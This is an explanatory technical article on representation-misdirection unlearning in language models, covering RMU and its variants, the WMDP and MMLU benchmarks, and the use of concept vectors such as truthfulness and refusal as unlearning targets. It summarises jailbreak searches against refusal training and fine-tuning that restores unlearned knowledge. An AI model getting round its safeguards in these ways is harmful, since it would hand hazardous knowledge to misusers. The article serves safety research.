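# Representation misdirection in LLM unlearning and the side behaviours and capabilities it can elicit

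## Unlearning, internal representations and the question of the target vector

Representation misdirection is a form of machine unlearning, which is further training that aims to remove a large language model's knowledge of a chosen topic while keeping the rest. Most unlearning methods work on the model's answers, but this one works on its internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. For texts on the chosen topic, training pushes those numbers toward a target vector, which is fixed in advance and usually picked at random, so that the later stages of the model can no longer make good use of them. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead chose vectors that represent something, such as truthfulness or the refusal of a request. The model still forgot the topic, but its behaviour also changed on prompts unrelated to it.

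### Why developers unlearn, and why they seldom retrain

Developers train language models on text collected in bulk from the web, including some they would rather have left out. *RULE* (2025) lists copyrighted material, private information and toxic language. Privacy was the first concern. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) traces the field of unlearning to data protection law and the "right to be forgotten", under which a person can ask a company to erase records about them.

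Hazardous knowledge became a target for unlearning later, and it differs from earlier targets because it covers a whole subject and no list of records defines it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted models to lose knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer system. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model without the knowledge has little to give away even when a jailbreak works. They accept that unlearning also removes knowledge with legitimate uses, since defenders need the same facts about software vulnerabilities as attackers, and they suggest that companies keep the original model available to vetted professionals.

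The clean way to remove knowledge from a model would be to delete the texts that contain it from the training data and retrain from scratch. For a large model, every new request would then require a training run that can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. Developers would also have to find all the texts, and facts about viral genetics, for example, appear in papers, textbooks and forum posts. Many developers start from a model that someone else pretrained, so they have no original run to repeat. Zephyr-7B, the open chat model on which researchers test most of the methods discussed here, was built on Mistral-7B, which another company had pretrained. Unlearning requires far less training. Dang and colleagues, for example, use 500 update steps.

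Unlike retraining a model without the texts, unlearning cannot guarantee that no trace of them remains, because the model has already been trained on them. When Li and colleagues further trained an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity texts it had unlearned, its performance recovered. Dang and colleagues concede that their methods may mask knowledge and leave it in the weights. In this literature, "forgetting" therefore means only that the model stops giving right answers when asked in the ordinary way.

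### Two sets of texts and a two-part loss

An unlearning run needs a forget set of texts whose knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set of texts on which it should stay as it was. For biology, Li and colleagues filled the forget set with scientific papers from the PubMed database, the same ones they had drawn their test questions from. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "binary exploitation", had another language model grade each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail, and kept those that scored 9 or more. Neither set includes the test questions, because the aim is to remove knowledge of a whole subject using a limited sample of texts, which is harder than making the model fail questions it has already seen.

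Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses, a loss being a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss falls as the model does worse, in some specified sense, on the forget set. The retain loss rises as the model drifts from the base model (the model before unlearning) on the retain set, and a frozen copy of the base model usually serves as the reference. The weights $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ set the trade-off between the two losses. Dang and colleagues hold the forget weight at 1 and search for a good retain weight, which is either 1,200 or 20 in most of their experiments, depending on the method. The raw values mean little because the two losses are on different scales, but a badly chosen ratio produces a model that has forgotten either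 nothing or too much.

The retain set deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Li and colleagues collected harmless texts on biology and computing to use as retain sets, but chose Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because the method worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Texts on closely related topics retaught the model the knowledge being removed. Most later work on the method has also used Wikitext. The retain loss therefore directly preserves how the model processes encyclopaedia prose. It protects other behaviours, such as declining a request or judging the tone of a film review, only to the extent that they rely on the same internal mechanisms.

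### Acting on the output or on the activations

Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The most direct and widely used approach, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), works on output probabilities. Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, while gradient ascent lowers it for forget texts. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, and *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) warns of exploding gradients. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the updates as a text becomes less likely. If $r$ is the ratio of the current probability to that of the frozen model, NPO's gradient on each text is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks toward zero. With $\beta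 = 0.1$, the value Dang and colleagues use, it is below a fifth once a passage has become ten billion times less probable, which is equivalent to making each of ten words ten times less probable. A related method, adapted from direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer, and *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the model may then give this reply to questions it should still answer. All of these methods specify the model's output but leave open how its internal state must change to produce it. Activation-based methods use a forget loss that specifies a target for the internal state, and the output follows from that.

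### Layers, the residual stream and representations

Zephyr-7B, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers in turn. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Each block computes a correction, also 4,096 numbers long, and adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

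The MLP matters most for unlearning. It expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and applies a nonlinear function. A matrix called the down-projection then reduces the result to 4,096 numbers, which are added to the stream. Following Li and colleagues, Dang and colleagues measure both losses at layer 7 and train only the down-projections of layers 5, 6 and 7, which hold about 176 million weights, or 2.4 per cent of the model. Later layers keep their old weights but receive altered input.

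Activations are the numbers that a model computes for a particular text, whereas its weights stay the same across texts. A representation is a vector of activations at a given layer. Dang and colleagues average the MLP's output at layer 7 over all the tokens of a text, so a passage of up to 500 tokens becomes a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The training objective requires only the distances between points. Li and colleagues introduced the original method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which penalises the squared distance between the activations of forget texts and a fixed random vector, and uses the same kind of distance to keep the activations of retain texts close to those of the frozen model.

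The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a high-level concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, corresponds to a direction in the model's representation space. The literature uses this claim in three senses. In the sense that matters for unlearning, adding a vector along the direction would strengthen the concept in the model's behaviour, and removing the component along it would weaken the concept.

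### Reading WMDP and MMLU together

Researchers evaluate the unlearning of hazardous knowledge with two multiple-choice tests. Li and colleagues built the first, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), with specialists in each field at a cost of over $200,000. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They did not try to unlearn the chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, they wrote questions on knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. The second test, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. Every question in both tests has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The evaluator counts the letter from A to D that the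 model rates most probable as its answer.

After successful unlearning, a model's WMDP score should be close to the chance level of 25 and its MMLU score close to where it was. Both scores are needed, because a model with ruined weights would also score 25 on WMDP. In the experiments of Dang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B begins at 54.4 on WMDP (the average of biology and cybersecurity) and 58.4 on MMLU, and after RMU it scores 26.5 and 55.3. It therefore loses about 95 per cent of its above-chance score on WMDP and 9 per cent on MMLU. Older methods do much worse on the two measures together. Li and colleagues applied one of them, SSD, which dampens the weights most important to the forget set, to the same model. MMLU fell by 17 points, while the WMDP biology score fell only from 63.7 to 50.2.

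The average over 57 subjects can hide a good deal, as their figures by subject for Zephyr-7B show:

| Test (per cent correct) | Base model | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 |
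| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

Accuracy on virology has fallen to chance, although the MMLU virology questions are introductory and nobody intended the model to forget them. Accuracy on chemistry has not changed. The overall MMLU score, which fell by one point, does not show either result. It is even less informative about behaviour that MMLU does not test, such as whether the model now refuses more readily.

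The pairing remains standard. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both use it on Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model that is very small by the standards of current commercial systems. However, scores are not always comparable between papers. *UnlearningSoup* combines the biology and cybersecurity scores using a root mean square, while Dang and colleagues use a plain average. Li and colleagues and Dang and colleagues also report slightly different MMLU scores even for the base model.

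### The neglected destination

For two years, most users of RMU treated the target vector as a detail, because tests during the method's development had suggested that its direction didn't matter. The first version, which Li and colleagues called CUT, steered the model's activations on hazardous texts toward a direction meant to represent a novice, so that the model would process a virology text as if it had never studied virology. In further tests, a random vector of the same length worked equally well, and the forgetting appeared to come from making the activations larger. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the novice direction and renamed the method.

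That finding covered how much hazardous knowledge the model lost and how much general ability it kept, but not how the model behaves once its activations have been redirected. Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. Asked about it after unlearning, an RMU model produces a made-up description of the drug, while a model unlearned by NPO repeats meaningless tokens. Both would count as having forgotten, and a multiple-choice test would hardly distinguish them. It also remains open how the choice of target vector affects the model. A random vector has no particular meaning to the later layers, but a vector for truthfulness or refusal might, and those layers also process every other prompt.

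## How steering activations toward a random vector produces forgetting

Li and colleagues describe RMU in ten lines of pseudocode. It has taken longer to explain why such a crude procedure makes a model forget virology, and researchers still disagree about whether it removes the knowledge or only makes it unreachable.

### The procedure

The developer draws a vector with one entry for each dimension of the activations (4,096 for Zephyr-7B). Each entry is a random number between 0 and 1, and the developer then rescales the whole vector to length 1. This vector, $u$, stays the same for the entire run. A coefficient $c$ sets how long the activations of forget texts should become, so the target is $c\,u$. At each training step the model processes some forget texts and some retain texts, and the frozen copy of the base model processes the retain texts too. If $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation of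 token $t$ at the chosen layer $\ell$ in the model under training, and $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ the same activation in the frozen copy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Big[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\|_2^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\Big[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\|h_\theta(t)-h_{\text{ref}}(t)\|_2^2\Big]$$

where $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the forget text $x_f$ and the retain text $x_r$, and $\alpha$ is the retain weight. The forget part falls as each token's activation approaches $c\,u$, whatever the token is and whatever came before it. The usual settings for Zephyr-7B are layer 7, $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1{,}200$. Each of the 4,096 numbers in the target then lies between 0 and about 0.18.

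Training changes only the down-projections of layers 5, 6 and 7, so the layers above them do not need to run, which saves memory on larger models. To remove two subjects, Li and colleagues alternate between one update on biology and one on cybersecurity. On Yi-34B, a chat model almost five times the size of Zephyr-7B, biology accuracy fell from 75.3 to 30.7 per cent, while MMLU accuracy fell by two points.

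The forgetting also extends beyond the public test questions. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. This fits the training loss, which requires the same three matrices to keep activations on Wikitext nearly unchanged while moving activations on virology papers far from their original values. In effect, training builds a detector for the topic into the matrices. A harmless question that resembles the forget texts can also trigger this detector, which is probably why the model does worse on MMLU's introductory virology questions.

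### Length, direction and the later layers

Li and colleagues attribute the forgetting to longer activations, which they suggest later layers cannot easily process, but they give no derivation. One plausible mechanism is that every attention block and MLP in these models first rescales a token's vector to a standard length, so a large added component shrinks everything else in proportion.

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with a variant of the loss that adds a fixed random vector to the original activation instead of replacing it. WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4 to 26.5, and the cosine similarity between the old and new representations was 0.11. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original, it must be about nine times as long, so the original remains only a small part of what the later layers receive.

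The direction can be arbitrary, but it has to stay the same throughout training. When Dang and colleagues drew a new random vector at every step, the model hardly forgot anything (its WMDP score stayed at 53.1) and the similarity was 0.98. They attribute this to updates cancelling each other out. The point with the lowest average squared distance to a moving target is the target's average position, and random vectors pointing in all directions average to zero.

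RMU's random vector can point in only a limited range of directions because all its entries are positive. Two independent draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, or an angle of about 41 degrees, whereas two vectors drawn uniformly from all directions in 4,096 dimensions would be almost perpendicular. Repeating RMU with new draws is therefore a weaker test of whether direction matters than it looks.

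### From steered activations to unsure answers

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers offers a more formal account. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, study the logits, the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. They assume that unlearning has worked, so that the activation of every token in a forget text equals $c\,u+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error with variance $\eta$ in each dimension. Let $g$ stand for everything the later layers do and $W$ for the final matrix that produces the logits. Because $\epsilon$ is small, they replace $g$ by its linear approximation near $c\,u$, with derivative $J$:

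$$W g(c\,u+\epsilon)\approx W g(c\,u)+W J\epsilon$$

A linear function of a normally distributed error is normally distributed, so the logits have mean $W g(c\,u)$ and covariance $\eta\,W J J^\top W^\top$.

The mean does not depend on the question, so any information specific to the prompt has to come through the error $\epsilon$. The model can therefore favour the right answer only by luck or by using information that the training failed to remove. This is a good explanation of why accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

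The paper concludes that steering makes the logits random, which lowers the model's confidence and leads to wrong or nonsensical text. This goes further than the proposition. As the error shrinks, so does the variance, and a perfectly unlearned model would produce the same logits for every forget prompt. Those logits could be confident or not, depending on how the later layers respond to $c\,u$. The derivation also assumes that every token reaches the target, which fits the per-token loss of Li and colleagues better than the version in the 2024 paper, where the activations are averaged over the text.

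The evidence that RMU lowers the model's confidence is empirical. Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B 3,260 WMDP questions before and after RMU, had it generate 30 tokens for each, and recorded the highest logit at every token. After RMU, these values were lower and less spread out. The highest logit is an imperfect measure of confidence, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits and would not change if all the logits fell by the same amount. The results are consistent with lower confidence but do not establish it.

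### Why RMU fails in deeper layers

The 2024 paper has stronger evidence about the coefficient. A larger $c$ lowered WMDP accuracy faster and further, aligned the activations almost perfectly with $u$, and lowered MMLU accuracy more. When $c$ was fixed at 6.5 and the unlearning layer in Zephyr-7B was varied from 3 to 31, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 onward.

The failure occurs because activations grow longer with depth. In the early layers, forget-text activations started out shorter than the target length of 6.5 and grew toward it during training. From layer 11 on, they were already longer than the target, and training did not change their length, so the forget loss never converged. The formula allows a target shorter than the starting length, but such a target does not work in practice, which is some of the better evidence that growth in length causes the damage.

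Adaptive RMU, the remedy proposed in the same paper, ties the target to the length of the original activation. It replaces $c\,u$ with

$$\beta\,\|h_{\text{ref}}(x_f)\|\,u$$

where $\beta$ is a constant factor. The authors tried 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5, so the target is always five times as long as the starting activation. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, biology accuracy came out 15.6 per cent lower than with RMU, and cybersecurity accuracy 9.6 per cent lower. At layer 7, where RMU already works, Adaptive RMU brought biology down from 28.8 to 23.7 but also took MMLU from 56.8 to 55.0. A biology score below 25 is no better than one at 25, so some of that extra force bought nothing. The authors concede that someone still has to tune $\beta$ by hand, although one search over $\beta$ replaces a separate search over $c$ for each layer.

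### Weighting the dimensions

RMU and Adaptive RMU treat all dimensions of the activation alike. In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute collateral damage to this, because hazardous and harmless texts rely on many of the same dimensions. Their method, SRMU, averages the activations over forget texts ($v_f$) and over retain texts ($v_r$). It gives each dimension an importance of $\log(1+v_f/(v_r+\varepsilon))$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, then rescales these values so that the largest is 1. Each dimension's target is its rescaled importance times a shared coefficient and a random sign (+1 or −1), so dimensions that are much more active on forget texts than on retain texts have targets far from zero.

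The loss also acts on the other dimensions, because a dimension with an importance near zero has a target near zero, which may differ from its original value. This seems to do little harm. When Chen and colleagues set the whole target to zero, WMDP stayed at 53.9 and MMLU at about 58. That result also fits the claim about length, because shrinking activations did not make the model forget.

They compared the methods on Zephyr-7B with two retain sets, Wikitext and texts on the same subject as the forget set. About a fifth of the individual words in the same-subject biology texts overlapped with the forget set.

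| Method | WMDP, Wikitext retain set | MMLU, Wikitext retain set | WMDP, same-subject retain set | MMLU, same-subject retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 |

With Wikitext, SRMU beats RMU on MMLU by only a fifth of a point, or about thirty questions. In the same-subject results, SRMU removes about 57 per cent of the above-chance WMDP score, against 33 per cent for RMU, with a similar loss of general knowledge. That is a real improvement, but SRMU's score of 37.7 is still well above chance, and the paper's description of it as "robust" under these conditions is generous.

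The paper's evidence on direction is harder to interpret. Replacing the ±1 vector with the kind of random vector RMU uses hardly changed the results (MMLU 56.7, WMDP 27.6), as one would expect if direction is unimportant. But a vector of all +1 entries cut MMLU to 28.8, close to guessing, even though it is exactly as long as the ±1 vector and only about 30 degrees from a typical RMU vector. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the mixed signs are necessary, but a difference in target length or an unstable run could also be responsible.

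### Collapse to a single point

At each position in a text, a language model turns the preceding tokens into a representation and predicts the next token from it, so to reproduce the text, the representation must carry information about the next token. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) bases its method, PINT, on this idea. PINT trains the model to make the representation and the next token as close as possible to statistically independent on the forget set. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which, with suitable similarity functions, is zero exactly when two variables are independent.

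The paper then asks for comparison what RMU's forget loss demands. For representations $z_1,\dots,z_m$ with mean $\bar z$, the average squared distance to the target splits into two parts:

$$D=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\|z_j-c\,u\|^2=\|\bar z-c\,u\|^2+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\|z_j-\bar z\|^2$$

The distance from $\bar z$ to $c\,u$ falls as the whole cloud of points moves to the target. The remaining sum falls only as the points close in on one another, and it reaches zero when all of them coincide. RMU therefore relocates the forget representations and also collapses them to one point. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that this is more than independence requires:

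$$\text{HSIC}\le L_k^2\,\hat p_{\max}\,D$$

Here $L_k$ is a constant of the similarity function and $\hat p_{\max}$ is the share of the most common token in the batch. A small RMU loss implies small dependence, but small dependence does not imply a small loss. Another theorem in the paper bounds how many forget-set tokens a model can predict beyond chance by a factor times $\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$. That factor depends on the model and could grow during training, although in the paper's experiments it never cancelled the gain from lower HSIC.

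An example of the difference between RMU and PINT is a text about a fictitious author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU sends every token of that text to the same point, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model has to give the same occupation for each or none at all. With PINT, the model can give two different wrong answers, such as an actor and a literature professor.

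The inequality holds for every $u$ and every $c$, so this explanation of forgetting does not constrain the choice of target, which could stand for a concept. However, the proof concerns the final layer, while RMU acts at layer 7. An exact collapse at layer 7 would carry through to the end, but later layers can amplify the small differences that an approximate collapse leaves behind. Collapse also cannot fully explain forgetting. The variant in *Beyond forgetting* that adds a random vector to each original activation would preserve all the differences between texts if it fitted its targets perfectly, yet its WMDP score still fell to 26.5. It seems that a model can lose access to an answer either because the signal is gone or because something much larger masks it. Chen and colleagues describe RMU itself in the variant's additive form, which is not the loss that Li and colleagues published.

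### What a user sees

A user would notice little change on ordinary prompts after RMU. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, Zephyr-7B scored 7.33 before RMU and 7.10 after it. The same model scored 1.00 after LLMU and 1.43 after SCRUB, two older unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tried.

Some answers on the forgotten topic are fluent but false, like the made-up description of Vioxx. Others are garbled, and Li and colleagues saw gibberish when they attacked an unlearned model. For someone with a legitimate question, a fluent false answer is arguably worse than gibberish, because nothing warns them that it is wrong. Making the model say that it does not know requires a different target vector.

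### Erased or masked

On the WMDP project's website, Li and colleagues contrasted unlearning with refusal training and wrote that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". As evidence, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. Li and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak on Yi-34B, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. It extracted the answers from the base model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model, trained with an earlier version of the method, still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours.

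Neither result is much evidence about whether the weights still hold the knowledge. A probe at layer 7 or above reads activations that training has scrambled, so a low score there shows that the training loss had its intended effect. The 2024 analysis by Dang and colleagues explains the jailbreak's failure without assuming any erasure. The jailbreak's search relies on gradients, which indicate how changing a token would alter the output. If the activation at layer 7 stays near $c\,u$ whatever the tokens are, those gradients are close to zero and can't guide the search. The jailbreak test also covered only one prompt from each subject.

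One reason to think RMU masks knowledge rather than erasing it is that it changes so few of the model's weights. Any knowledge stored in the later layers is still there, but those layers no longer receive the input needed to retrieve it. Changes to an unlearned model's weights can bring its accuracy back close to that of the base model. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues call this "superficial masking", as opposed to "true erasure", and concede that their own models may only mask knowledge. Those models use the same mechanism as RMU, so the concession probably applies to RMU too.

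Part of the dispute is about what unlearning should achieve. One standard is the model that would have resulted from training without the forget set, and another is a model that knows nothing of the subject. The narrower aim of undoing the effect of particular texts could be called "untraining", a word from the title of a 2026 paper by Triantafillou and colleagues, *Is your algorithm unlearning or untraining?* Shkabrii and colleagues use both standards, comparing with a retrained model on some benchmarks and with random guessing on WMDP. The two can conflict. A model that had never processed the PubMed papers in the forget set would probably still have learned a good deal of virology from textbooks and would score well above 25%, so RMU removes too much by the standard of retraining.

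It may also remove too little by that same standard. Shkabrii and colleagues test for this without asking the model questions. They add random noise to some training examples and check after unlearning whether the model's gradients still correlate with that noise. PINT, their own method, was the only one in their comparison that made the noise undetectable while keeping the model nearly as useful as before. Although the result comes from PINT's developers, it shows how a model can stop giving answers and still carry measurable traces of the texts those answers came from.

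The importance of erasing knowledge rather than masking it depends on who holds the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their models on their own servers, where users see only the output and the company can unlearn just before deploying a model. In that setting, masked knowledge may be nearly as safe as erased knowledge. They say their method does not address relearning in models whose weights anyone can download.

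## How a concept vector is found and used as the target

If forgetting depends mainly on how far training pushes a text's activations, the developer can choose the direction of the push for another purpose. Dang and colleagues choose a direction that stands for a concept such as truthfulness. This can work only if the model represents the concept as a direction, which researchers define in several different ways.

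### Three versions of the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis comes from work on word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "king" to "queen" in an early language model was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Such arithmetic did not always work. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. The hypothesis has still become popular, and they count 447 papers from 2025 that use the term.

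Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. In the subspace version, the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", lie along one line. In the measurement version, a linear function of the representation predicts the concept, for example whether the next word will be French. In the intervention version, adding a vector to the representation changes the concept without changing others. Dang and colleagues find their vectors by measurement and then use them for intervention, so their method depends on the same vectors working for both.

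Park and colleagues work out when they do. At its last layer, a language model gives the word $y$ after the text $x$ the probability

$$P(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)\big)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the final representation of the text and $\gamma(y)$ is a vector that the model stores for the word. It follows that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

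If the differences between "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and other such pairs all point along one vector $\gamma_W$, that vector's dot product with $\lambda(x)$ also measures the concept, as how strongly the text favours the female word of a pair.

To change a concept $W$, one adds a vector $\lambda_W$ to the representation $\lambda(x)$. This vector must have a positive dot product with $\gamma_W$, the vector that measures $W$, and a zero dot product with the measuring vector of every concept that can vary independently of $W$. $\lambda_W$ can't always be $\gamma_W$ itself, because $\gamma_W$ can fail the second condition. Suppose the dot product with (1, 0) measures truthfulness and the dot product with (1, 1) measures formality. Adding (1, 0) to a representation raises both measurements by 1, whereas adding (1, −1) raises truthfulness by 1 and leaves formality unchanged.

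Park and colleagues reconcile the two by changing the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Training does not single out the ordinary rule. If someone multiplied every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every text vector by the inverse transpose of $A$, the model would make exactly the same predictions, although the angles between word vectors would have changed. They therefore look for an inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular, and estimate one from the covariance of the word vectors:

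$$\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^\top\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b$$

With this "causal inner product", the intervention vector is $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W$, so a single concept vector serves both purposes once the space is rescaled to match. Many other inner products also meet the condition, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them.

They found linear representations of gender, language and several other concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Their evidence that independent concepts are perpendicular is weaker than it first seemed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not, and Lee and colleagues cite work showing that even random concepts become nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

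A bigger difficulty for unlearning is that the theory covers only the last layer. Dang and colleagues work at layer 7 of 32 with the ordinary inner product, and Lee and colleagues warn against using last-layer theorems to justify claims about earlier layers. The case for earlier layers is experimental: probes and steering usually work best in the middle of a network, though nobody has explained why. One investigation of six behaviours, including refusal and truthfulness, found the best results at the 15th of 28 layers. Layer 7 comes well before the middle of Zephyr-7B, and Dang and colleagues took it from RMU, which aimed to make the model forget.

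### Concepts that need more than one direction

The strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature by a direction, is false. Researchers have found that GPT-2 and Mistral-7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The step from Monday to Tuesday therefore points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so adding one fixed vector cannot move every day forward by one. Lee and colleagues also list models that place numbers along a spiral when adding them, and a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric layers.

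Researchers disagree about whether refusal corresponds to a single direction. Dang and colleagues rely on a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which reports that a single direction mediates refusal. Another paper, cited in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models (2026)*, describes the geometry of refusal using "concept cones", each of which contains a range of directions. If many of these directions can trigger a refusal, adding any one of them should still make a model refuse, but removing one would leave the others in place. A cone would therefore be a bigger problem for a method that removes a concept than for one that adds it.

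No counterexample can refute the weak form, that models represent some features by directions, because the feature tested may not be one of the "some". Lee and colleagues ask for claims that an experiment could refute. Such a claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the texts used to test it. It also has to specify whether a linear function can read the feature from the representation, which is all that a successful probe establishes, or whether the model uses the feature when it produces an answer.

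The definition of the feature matters as much as the layer. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The probes were 62 to 75 per cent accurate when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99 per cent accurate when the labels were "mine" and "yours". A researcher who tried only the colours would have wrongly concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

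### From labelled answers to a unit vector

Truthfulness is one of the better-supported examples of a concept vector. *Beyond the Black Box (2026)* reports that Marks and Tegmark found a direction along which a linear probe could distinguish true statements from false ones across topics and datasets.

Dang and colleagues build their truth vector from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat falsehoods common among people. They pair each question with true answers, which they label 1, and untrue answers, which they label 0, and set aside half of the material for testing. For each remaining pair of question and answer, they compute the base model's representation $h$ at layer 7. They then fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the answer is true as

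$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma(v^\top h+b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting chooses the 4,096 weights in $v$ and the threshold $b$ so that the estimates match the labels as closely as possible. The concept vector is $w=v/\|v\|$, the weights rescaled to length 1. In two dimensions, a probe with weights (3, 4) has length 5 and gives the concept vector (0.6, 0.8).

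The probe correctly classified about 71 per cent of the validation examples for Zephyr-7B, so the separation was far from clean. Other ways of finding the vector also worked, though not equally well.

The recipe for the other concepts differs only in the two sets of texts:

| Concept | One set | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | questions with true answers | questions with untrue answers |
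| Sentiment | positive film reviews | negative film reviews |
| Refusal | harmful instructions | harmless instructions |
| Stereotyping | sentences completed with a stereotype | sentences completed with an anti-stereotype |
| Output language | a text with a request to continue in French, for example | a text without the request |

Dang and colleagues call these sets counterfactual. Park and colleagues use the term for pairs that differ in only one concept. The language prompts come close to meeting that definition, but the refusal sets do not. Their harmful instructions come from AdvBench, a collection of requests written to test safety training, and their harmless ones come from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so the two sets differ in subject and style as well as in harmfulness. Park and colleagues point out that a probe can pick up such correlations. For example, if French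 texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French would partly measure gender.

The "refusal" vector also has a misleading name. Its probe is trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and no example in either set contains a refusal. Adding the vector should make the later layers process a prompt as harmful, which should lead a safety-trained model to refuse. This is a reasonable way to produce refusals, but harmfulness and refusal are different features, and the Othello probes show that such differences can matter.

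The texts used to compute the vector also differ from those it is applied to during unlearning. The truth vector comes from short questions and answers, while the forget set consists of passages from biology papers and code repositories. Only experiments can show whether the direction represents the same concept in a virology paper. Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that one vector may be too simple to represent concepts that have several aspects or are entangled with others.

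### Adding the concept: RAd

The argument for using a concept vector starts from Li and colleagues' explanation of RMU. If a long random vector makes a model forget by flooding the residual stream with noise, an equally long concept vector should flood it too, but with a signal that later layers can use. This reasoning leads to the Controllable Side Effect Hypothesis, which predicts that moving a model's forget-text representations toward a concept direction will remove the target knowledge, preserve general knowledge and also produce behaviour or abilities that correspond to the concept.

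The training loss has terms only for removing target knowledge and preserving general knowledge. No term covers a film review or an ordinary question, so the predicted change on such prompts must have another source. This prediction is also the part of the hypothesis that an experiment can most clearly refute. The hypothesis would be wrong if a concept vector changed the model's behaviour no more than a random vector of the same length.

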